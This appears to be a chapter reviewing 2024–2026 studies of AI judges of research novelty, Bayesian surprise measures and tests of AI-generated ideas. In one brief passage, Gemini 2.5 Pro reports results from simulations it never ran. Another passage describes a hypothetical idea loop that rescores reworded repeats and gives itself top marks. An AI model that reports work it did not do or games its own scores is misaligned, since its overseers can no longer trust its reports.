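*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of novelty judges so far. Its labels come from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages in which a reviewer called a contribution new or denied that it was. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with 47 of the classifications.

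A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. Low-novelty papers had to meet the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones, which the judges read as abstracts without results. Because ratings and acceptance are part of the definition, the labels mix novelty with quality, as reviewers' own novelty scores do.

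In a second test, Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the low-novelty papers with AI-generated ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas, each in one attempt and from only the name of a research area. The researchers assumed that each idea was less novel than the paper paired with it.

Each of the six judges saw every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea with more votes won. The standard prompt explained at length what counts as novel and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Three short prompts differed only slightly from one another:

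- **Reviewers, yes or no.** Reviewers for a top conference judged one idea novel and the other not. Which one did they judge novel?
- **No reviewers.** Which idea is novel?
- **Reviewers, more or less.** Reviewers judged one idea more novel than the other. Which one?

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in the test with generated ideas, with a tie counting as half:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers, yes or no | No reviewers | Reviewers, more or less |
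|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 | 62.7 |

If ties count as failures, GPT-5.4 was 93.5% accurate when the prompt mentioned the reviewers' yes-or-no verdict. Its accuracy fell to 40.9%, worse than a coin toss, when the prompt left the verdict out.

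One might object that some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas could really be more novel than the papers. That would change the accuracies, but GPT-5.4 would be just as unstable. Let a be the share of pairs that only the first prompt got right, and b the share that only the second got right. The share of pairs D on which the two verdicts differ must then satisfy

D ≥ a + b ≥ |a − b| = 52.6%

Anyone can calculate D without knowing which idea is more novel. The two verdicts conflicted on 86 of the 154 pairs, so D was 55.8%. At most one verdict on each of those pairs can be right, even if every label in the study is wrong.

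The two prompts set slightly different tasks, however. A model told about reviewers may look for the text that resembles an accepted paper, which is easier than judging novelty. To remove clues from style, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a plan with a purpose and a mechanism. GPT-5.4's gap between the two prompts then grew to 68 points. The content of an idea could still reveal its source, so I would not read Claude Opus 4.6's 100% as perfect judgement of novelty.

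It is also hard to predict which judge a change will affect. On pairs of human papers, the same change in wording moved Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and GPT-5.4 by only about 7, so a developer who tested only on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge.

The judge's prompt can also change which of two generators looks better. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those from Claude Opus 4.5, it preferred the Opus ideas in 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the yes-or-no question about reviewers. Both prompts were used on the same ideas.

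### More papers, more thinking

Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five related abstracts for each idea, which helped some judges by up to 16 points and others not at all. They then read ten cases in which GPT-5.4's verdict was correct without the abstracts but wrong with them. In some, GPT-5.4 matched each part of an idea to a different abstract and dismissed the whole as a combination, although the reviewers had praised that combination. In others, it recognised a generic idea as familiar without the abstracts, but called it novel with them because none of the five covered it completely. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to judge novelty relative to the supplied work, so it was in effect comparing each idea with only five papers.

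A better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search the web as often as it liked before marking each idea as novel or not. The measure here was macro-F1. For one class, such as "novel", F1 combines precision P (the share of ideas given that label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of ideas deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost.

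Longer reasoning made little difference either. Reducing it lowered scores by at most 7 points and raised GPT-5.4's pointwise score on human papers by 6. Two purpose-built systems, Shahid and colleagues' Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's judge, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt on the same model.

### A professor reads the hard cases

To check the assumption about the generated ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. They chose 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong and five that it had got right. Over about five hours, the professor picked the human idea in all 30 pairs and found none of the generated ideas novel. The professor called one of them, on cause and effect between sound and video, a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques.

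This is good support for the labels because it comes from the pairs where they were most in doubt, but it is one person's opinion. The comparison also favored the human ideas, which came from some of the best-rated papers at the conference, while the generator was an older model given one attempt and no literature. The result shows that a strong judge can prefer ideas that an expert finds generic, but it is weak evidence of how novel a better generator's ideas would be.

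### Research questions and narrowness

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested judges on research questions alone, not methods. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work. Six models then read that earlier work and proposed five questions of their own.

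Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared the best of each model's five questions with the authors' single question, which gives the model an advantage. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they marked the questions separately, and in 49.1% when they saw them together.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing the source of either question. The table shows which question each evaluator found less obvious:

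| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The authors' questions benefited from hindsight, since they came from finished, well-cited papers. Style is less likely to explain the experts' preference, because a model wrote the text of both questions.

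The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, often a small change to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges which question was less tied to a single paper, dataset or metric. Now both judges favored the authors' questions, one in 82% of pairs and the other in 90%. The judges' agreement with the first expert rose from 22–28% of pairs to 72–76%, and their agreement with the second rose from 34–40% to 46–50%.

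The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always picked the authors' question, without reading either one, would have agreed with the first expert 78% of the time and with the second 56%. Asking about narrowness led the judges to favor the authors' questions overall, as the experts did, but there is no sign that it helped them identify the pairs in which an expert preferred GPT-5.5's question.

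The judges may even have been rewarding narrow questions. When a revised prompt led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader ones, its average mark for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46 out of 3. Comparing embeddings would not have revealed the problem, because the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated questions were.

A judge can also prefer well-written text to an idea that someone has tried. In a blind study by Li and Chen, a judge compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. It preferred the rewrite in ten of 26 pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, but the judge could assess them only by their wording.

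### The mark that no model gave correctly

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas, each with about 25 related abstracts. The ideas come from papers reviewed for ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate novelty scores. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose reviewers roughly agreed, had a model summarise each paper's idea, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative").

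They tested seven models (three Llama models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B, o3 and GPT-5) on 277 of the ideas. Only fifteen of these had a true mark of 1, which is a small sample, but none of the models gave a 1 to any of them. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2.

The models' reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new, and it invented almost nothing. A sensible explanation can easily lead an owner to trust the score beside it, which would be a mistake here.

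Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three GPT-5.6 models, and the best macro-F1 rose to 23.4. A judge that answered 3 every time would be right for 31.4% of the ideas, with an average error of 0.86 marks. GPT-5 was right for 28.9%, with an average error of 0.93. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the highest accuracy was 33.6% and the smallest average error was 0.87. The marks contain some information, since the best correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.213, but an owner could hardly use them to sort individual ideas.

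### How far experts agree

In 2024, Si and colleagues had more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing write and review research ideas. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had produced each idea. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The result is now dated because the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI ideas also lost their lead when researchers carried them out.

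The professor's 30 verdicts don't really contradict this result. In the 2024 study, participants wrote their ideas specifically for the study, and the generator selected its entries from thousands of candidates, whereas the professor compared highly rated conference papers with AI ideas from a single attempt. Either humans or AI can win such a comparison, depending on how each set of ideas was produced and selected.

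Si and colleagues' reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Experts in other studies did little better. The two in the RQ-Bench study agreed on 60% of pairs, compared with the roughly 49% that their overall preferences alone would produce. In reviews from 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's 61% of the time.

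Experts also have preferences that have little to do with novelty. Bao and colleagues sent scientists AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The 6,749 who replied were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An idea's chance of being true influenced their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty. Someone who wants an expert's opinion on novelty should therefore ask how novel the idea is, not whether the expert would pursue it.

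Averaging several experts reduces the noise. If the ratings of any two experts correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n experts is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three PhD students rated 20 ideas for Wang and colleagues. Their ratings correlated at 0.420 on local novelty, which compares an idea with the papers its generator received, but at only 0.143 on global novelty, which compares it with the wider literature. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take six such raters for local novelty. For global novelty it would take 24, and few owners could find that many qualified people for one batch of ideas.

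GPT-5.6 Luna's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.680 for local novelty and 0.504 for global novelty. These figures can't be compared directly with the lower agreement between students, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating. The formula gives a reliability of 0.33 for three students' global ratings, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about √0.33, or 0.58, which makes Luna's 0.504 very good.

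I still wouldn't rely on it much. With 20 ideas, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.77. The students and GPT-5.6 Luna also worked from the same papers, some of which GPT-5.6 Sol had found. If Sol's search missed the paper that mattered, they would all make the same mistake.

Older models did worse as judges in the much larger survey by Bao and colleagues. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. Part of the difference is that each human rating came from one scientist instead of an average of several. When o4-mini Deep Research had to say which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel, it was right 43% of the time.

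A Qwen3-14B model trained on the survey's expert ratings did better, reaching 69% on the same task in biology and 64% in social science. Bao and colleagues point out that this beats the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers were judging whole papers, so the comparison is loose. The model also learned from one kind of hypothesis, so an owner would have to check it again on route planners.

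### When a judge is good enough to screen

Screening asks less of a judge than a final verdict does. It only has to remove enough poor ideas, without losing too many good ones, for people to read or test what remains. The F1 scores that Sternlicht and colleagues report for their standard pointwise prompt imply the following numbers of accepted ideas:

| Judge | Novel papers | Low-novelty papers | Generated ideas |
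|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 of 154 | 32 of 145 | 4 of 154 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 of 154 | 10 of 145 | 0 of 154 |

If 100 of the loop's ten thousand paragraphs are new, Claude Opus 4.6 would keep 83 of them at these rates. If the other 9,900 are like the generated ideas in the study, it would also keep about 260 of those, and roughly one in four of the paragraphs it kept would be new. If they are more like the low-novelty papers, it would keep about 2,200 of them, and only one in 27 of the paragraphs it kept would be new. Either way, people would have far less to read but would miss 17 new paragraphs. GPT-5.4 would keep fewer of the paragraphs that aren't new, but it would lose more than half of the new ones.

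The owner can find out which case applies only by having experts mark a random sample of the loop's own ideas, including some that the judge rejected. It also makes sense to run the judge with two or three wordings of the prompt and send a person any idea whose verdict changes. The verdicts should not go back to the generator, or they would become internal scores.

A judge is most useful for narrow questions about texts in front of it. Even the 2024 models that Gupta and Pruthi tested usually recognised a disguised paper when they were given the original. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also agreed fairly well on local novelty (0.654). If the prompt included the zone idea from the loop's database, a judge could probably discard outputs 1 and 2 of the route-planner example. There is much less evidence to support letting it choose between the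 musical keys and the new pruning test on novelty alone.

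## Measuring how much an idea changes what an observer expects

Musical keys and a new pruning test are both unfamiliar ideas, but only the pruning test changes what the company's engineers expect. They expect the keys to make no difference, and the planner takes its usual 40 minutes, so they learn nothing. With the pruning test, the planner takes 25 minutes, and they expect something different from then on. Researchers have built several measures on this difference. They record what an observer expects, show the observer some evidence and calculate how much the expectations have changed.

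In principle, such a measure gives low scores to both repetition and noise. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, compares a camera in a dark room with one facing a screen of white noise. An observer soon predicts every dark image perfectly but never learns to predict the noise. Both are boring because the observer's predictions can't improve in either case. A new regularity surprises the observer at first, then improves its predictions.

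### Bayesian surprise in numbers

Let p(h) be the probability an observer gives to hypothesis h before some evidence e, and p(h|e) the probability afterwards. Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two sets of beliefs, in bits:

S = Σ p(h|e) log₂ [p(h|e) / p(h)]

The sum covers all the hypotheses, and S is 0 if the evidence changes nothing.

Suppose an engineer gives output 5 a 20% chance of speeding up the planner, then races the old and new versions on five different mornings' parcels. Running times vary a little, so a version with no real advantage would still win half the races. Say a truly faster one would win 90%. The new version wins all five, which is (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19, times as likely if the rule works. The odds go from 1 to 4 against to nearly 5 to 1 in favor, and the probability rises from 20% to 83%:

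S = 0.83 log₂(0.83/0.20) + 0.17 log₂(0.17/0.80) ≈ 1.3 bits

Five more wins would raise the probability to 99% but add only 0.2 bits of surprise, since the engineer already expects them. For the musical keys, the engineer might start at 2%. Three wins and two losses would lower that to 0.5%, a surprise of 0.01 bits.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief. A colleague who knew of similar rules and began at 80% would get only 0.25 bits from the same first five races.

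### The noisy television

Early programs with artificial curiosity used a cruder signal. By Schmidhuber's account, a 1990 design rewarded a program for encountering things it predicted badly, a 1991 version rewarded it for improving its predictions, and a 1995 version rewarded it for the divergence between its beliefs before and after an observation. Itti and Baldi later named this divergence Bayesian surprise.

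The first design fails wherever something is random, because the prediction errors there never shrink. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) demonstrated this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the goal. A program given only that reward never found the goal, but when it was also rewarded for prediction errors, it typically learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and let the program change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually succeeded.

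*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half the cells show 200 random binary digits, freshly drawn at every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each digit, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the program trains. In the other half, the error can fall towards zero. A program that maximises its error will therefore end up staying in the random cells.

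Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the fall in error instead. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. On pure noise the two are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing from the observation, as measured by the same divergence as Bayesian surprise.

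A loop that generates ideas can have the same problem if it is rewarded for text that is hard to predict. Claude's ocean currents, which became liquefied nostalgia and then a deleted browser history, are unpredictable in much the same way as the noisy television.

### Saved bits and open-ended systems

A regularity also lets an observer describe the past more briefly, so Schmidhuber measures learning in bits saved. A log of 1,000 mornings, about half of them marked "late" with no visible pattern, takes about 1,000 bits to store. Then someone notices that the vans are late exactly when it rained overnight. The company already has the weather records, so if the rule takes 50 bits to write down, it saves 950 bits. Restating the rule saves nothing more, and adding a rain-health monitor only makes the description longer. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery, and his example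 is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that covers a vast number of observations.

Some things look like noise only because the observer is limited. A short program can compute every digit of π, but a learner that relies on the frequencies of recent digits would never predict the next one better than chance. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* similarly notes that, in its own programs, a poor learning algorithm can cause the television problem even in a world with no randomness.

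Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, extend the idea to a whole series of outputs. An observer who has seen the first t outputs predicts output T, and L(t, T) is the expected error. The series is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T, there is a T′ after T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
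- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the series always makes a given later output easier to predict.

An ordinary noisy television fails the novelty test once the observer has learned the probabilities, since the expected error then stops rising. If the television keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. GPT-4o's 101 rounds of rewriting its own instructions would probably fail the novelty test, because after fifty versions a reader can expect the same eight sections with new synonyms.

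No finite run can show that a system will always go on to produce things that are harder to predict, so Hughes and colleagues also let a system count as open-ended over a limited period. They describe AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levelled off. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. In their example, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them.

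### AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to search a dataset for discoveries, without being given a research question. The system runs on GPT-4o, which also serves as the observer.

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads the earlier results on one branch of the search and writes a new hypothesis about the data.
2. **Sample the belief.** The program asks n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the k "true" answers. It represents the belief as a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, a curve over the probability that the data support the hypothesis.
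3. **Run the analysis.** GPT-4o plans a test, writes Python code for it, corrects errors and interprets the output.
4. **Measure the shift.** The program asks n more times, now with the results in the prompt, and adds the new answers to the old counts. It then calculates the divergence between the two curves. The hypothesis counts as a surprise only if the average belief has crossed 0.5.
5. **Search further.** A tree search chooses where to continue. It favors branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has seldom visited.
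6. **Merge duplicates.** After the last round, the program groups hypotheses with similar embeddings, and GPT-4o decides which of them are equivalent.

Adding the new answers to the old ones in step 4 can make a small change count as a surprise when a much larger one does not. With ten samples each time, a change from no "true" answers to nine would not count, because the combined average is only 10/22. A change from four to seven would count, because the combined average is 12/22.

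Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. Five of the datasets came from the benchmark DiscoveryBench, fifteen from the benchmark BLADE, and one from an atlas of brain cells in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers compared AutoDiscovery's tree search with independent proposals, a single chain of proposals, a greedy search and a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other methods, and it found the most on 17 of the datasets.

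That shows only that the system is good at surprising GPT-4o. The human evaluation is more informative. People with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering rated 1,620 hypotheses, three people to each. The hypotheses came from searches that used four different rewards, three of which simply asked the model for its opinion:

| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
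|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| "Is this surprising?" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "Is this interesting?" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| "Is this useful?" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring how much the model's beliefs changed worked far better than asking it whether it was surprised. But people found the four sets of hypotheses equally interesting and useful. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. It could also mean that the more surprising hypotheses were no more useful. Surprise also doesn't show that a finding is new to the world. DiscoveryBench takes its datasets from published papers, so a finding that surprises the raters may already be in one of them.

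### The same discovery, twice

AutoDiscovery asks for the prior belief in a fresh prompt, without the results it has already found. If it found on Monday that zones save ten minutes, it could score the same finding as surprising on Tuesday, reworded to say "sectors", and count the repetition as progress.

In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hypothesis surprises an observer only because the observer has not considered earlier findings. With GPT-5-mini as the observer, runs of 200 hypotheses contained 85.1 surprises on average. When GPT-5-mini first read the 25 most similar earlier findings, the number fell by 31.8, or 37%. Human experts judged that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

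Using the corrected surprise as the search's reward barely changed the number of discoveries that were still surprising. The team then changed how the search picks its next hypothesis. It now skips any hypothesis if earlier findings have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, prefers hypotheses least like earlier ones, and discards duplicates as it goes. In runs of 500 hypotheses, these changes produced about 41 more corrected surprises, a 31% gain. Discarding duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain.

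Part of the gain comes from the setup, because GPT-5-mini both filtered the hypotheses and did the scoring. The team acknowledges that the filter can also remove a hypothesis that deserves a second test.

### Large shifts from weak evidence

If the engineer had raced the two planners five times on the same morning's parcels, the five wins might provide little more evidence than one. One win would raise the probability from 20% to 31%, a surprise of 0.05 bits. An engineer who treated the five wins as independent would still report 1.3 bits.

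AutoDiscovery can make the same kind of mistake. If it tested 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 would appear true by chance. In its actual runs, beliefs moved from "supported" to "unsupported" more often than the reverse, but those changes can also be wrong because a small sample or crude analysis can hide a real effect. Two annotators judged about 98% of the experiments they checked on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, but even a correct analysis can provide weak evidence.

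The observer may also update its beliefs incorrectly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' beliefs with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. In one test, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4 and three newer open models drifted far from the correct beliefs. The newer models came close to them when they used reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as an ideal observer.

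A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without a way to execute code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it hadn't run. With a Python tool, it matched the ideal observer.

These results are encouraging for newer models, but the prompt gave them every probability they needed. In open-ended research, someone has to judge how likely a result would be if the hypothesis were false, and the study did not test that. The study also found that beliefs collected in separate chats often contradicted one another, which is a concern for any system that uses separate prompts to collect a model's beliefs before and after.

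### What it costs to guide a model to an idea

In *Priced Guidance* (2026), Wen, Ma and Liang measure how far an idea lies from what a model would have proposed by itself. Their method resembles Twenty Questions. The model, called the generator, is not shown the target idea. It asks a multiple-choice question and gives each answer a probability. A second model, the guide, is given a summary of the target and picks an answer. If the generator gave that answer probability p, the answer adds −log₂ p bits to the measured distance. The questions continue until the generator proposes an idea that a judge accepts as equivalent to the target. A proposal that the judge accepts only some of the time adds extra bits.

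Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks. The generator gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the field, so that answer costs 1.74 bits. Three answers cost 7.38 bits in all. A generator without a guide would have to pick the same answers by luck, and the chance of that is the product of their probabilities. This gives the main theorem in its simplest form:

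P(the generator finds the idea without help) ≥ 2^(−K)

where K is the total cost in bits. For the ResNet illustration, the chance is at least 1 in 167.

The real targets were 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that a generator could recall from the title. Claude Fable 5 was the guide and GPT-5.5 the judge. To pass, a proposal had to contain the paper's central object and its defining mechanism. The median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open model GLM 5.3. A fifth generator, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The top three are effectively level, since their medians differ by less than those of two Opus 5 runs on an earlier set of papers, which were 72.4 and 77.5. Combining those three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits.

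Reproducing the summary word for word took GLM 5.3 a median of 1,147 bits, about eleven times as many as reaching the idea. Most of the information in a description of an idea is therefore in the wording, which helps explain why perplexity is a poor measure of novelty.

For Opus 5, the field and the type of contribution accounted for about 15 of the 72 bits in an average successful run, and missing keywords accounted for 44. In one example, Claude Fable 5 worked out that the target was a shared library of skills for AI agents but needed more help to reach the paper's organising concept, a "skill ontology". The models seem to find the right area more easily than the specific concept that makes a paper new.

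A value of 69.9 bits means only that the chance of producing that idea unaided is at least about 1 in 10²¹. This is a lower limit for one idea, so it does not mean good ideas are that rare.

An owner could reverse the method and measure how hard the loop's own outputs are to predict, although Wen and colleagues did not test this. Output 1 would be easy to predict for a model that had read the loop's database, but the musical keys would probably be hard. Difficulty is informative in the study because people had already singled out the papers. Padding might also make an output harder to predict. None of the five generators matched the report on the Kimi K3 model closely enough to pass, even with a more lenient judge, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to the many techniques the report combines. They also note that the method does not test whether a model can identify which ideas work.

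### Choosing an observer from outside the loop

Merging trips by the distance saved would surprise the company's engineers but not an operations researcher. Both reactions are correct, so a surprise score needs to be reported with its observer, just as a distance needs to be reported with its reference pool. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use a whole research community as the observer. They trained two models on 16,068 papers about language models, one to score whether a combination of ideas is coherent and another to score whether existing authors were in a position to think of it. They then looked for combinations that were coherent but out of the authors' reach. Such a combination may still be routine in another field, such as statistics.

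A language model used as the observer has the same gaps in its knowledge as one used as a judge, so an old result can score as surprising. A result the model has memorised will score as unsurprising, even if it would astonish every engineer at the company.

An observer counts as external only if its predictions are about something other than the generator's text. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that a curious system has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, which rules out scores based on a model's uncertainty about its own output. They add that a model with fixed weights does not itself learn from what it sees, so the system has to store any improvement elsewhere. The 2026 version of AutoDiscovery does this by retrieving its earlier findings.

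Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must choose its measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise it could discard the outputs and judge something it made up. They call an observer a "proxy observer" if its verdicts help to improve the system, because it is then no longer outside the system. By that standard, GPT-4o is a proxy observer in AutoDiscovery, since its surprise guides the search, while the human raters and the datasets were external.

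The delivery company could meet these conditions with little effort. Before each trial, an engineer would write down the running time they expect, then measure the actual time and withhold the difference from the loop. This would expose outputs 1, 2 and 4. It would not distinguish output 5 from output 3, because both could equally surprise an engineer who has never read the 1960s literature.

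## Testing ideas by experiment, running code and proof

The engineer who times the planner gets the same result however the loop words its idea. If the loop renames its zones "cantons", adds a zone-health monitor and gives itself ten out of ten, the planner still takes 40 minutes. Repetition counts, embedding distances and judges' marks are all based on a text, so rewording it can change them. A test measures the thing the text describes, so its result doesn't depend on models assessing one another's prose.

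Testing an idea still requires judgement, both to turn the words into something that runs and to define success. A poor implementation can make a good idea fail, and a loose definition of success can let a useless one pass. Tests also measure usefulness, not novelty, so output 3 passes as easily as output 5.

### Forty-three ideas carried out

The experts who rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones in the 2024 blind review read only proposals. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that review. Each researcher named preferred topics within natural language processing and received a random idea from one of them, without being told its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

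The participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews using a form much like the earlier one. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
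|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The human ideas changed little on the first three scores and lost 0.63 points overall. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four scores.

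The final scores are weaker evidence. The human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. Most of them, though not the difference in novelty, become significant when each review is counted separately, but that treats reviews of the same project as independent, which they are not. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

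The fall in novelty scores is odd, because testing a method doesn't change how much it resembles earlier ones. Perhaps the finished papers made the resemblance easier to see. Or perhaps reviewers give lower novelty scores to ideas that don't work, which would fit the way ICLR reviewers' novelty scores rise with quality. In both cases, an expert's novelty score for a proposal depends on more than how much it differs from earlier work.

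### Other explanations for the fall

The participants might have spoiled the AI ideas by changing them. They made an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to the experiments. In six AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters to save money and time. In one of these, the planned human study had been a major reason for the early excitement. When Si and colleagues removed all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

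Poor workmanship is also unlikely to be the cause. Reviewers rated the projects based on AI and human ideas almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and gave both 3.58 out of 5 for the code. Participants did spend less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113. This may have hurt the results, but it could also have resulted from them, since a method that fails early leaves less to develop. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, but only one did so because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

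The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many of them assumed the methods would work when they scored the ideas before the experiments. Afterwards they could see the results, the missing comparisons and the computing costs. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. An idea's early scores mostly predicted its later ones poorly, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

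All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, which take fewer resources to test than most research ideas. The sample is small and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so we can't assume the gap is the same size for the models of late 2026.

Testing each idea this way cost roughly $2,900, excluding computing costs, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and $50 per review. Testing the loop's ten thousand paragraphs the same way would take about a million hours.

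### Propose, run, score, keep

When an idea is a program, a computer can do the testing. *LabBook* (2026) traces this approach from FunSearch, published in 2024, through AlphaEvolve to successors such as ShinkaEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind:

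1. **Set up.** A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code that turns a candidate's performance into a number.
2. **Propose.** A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
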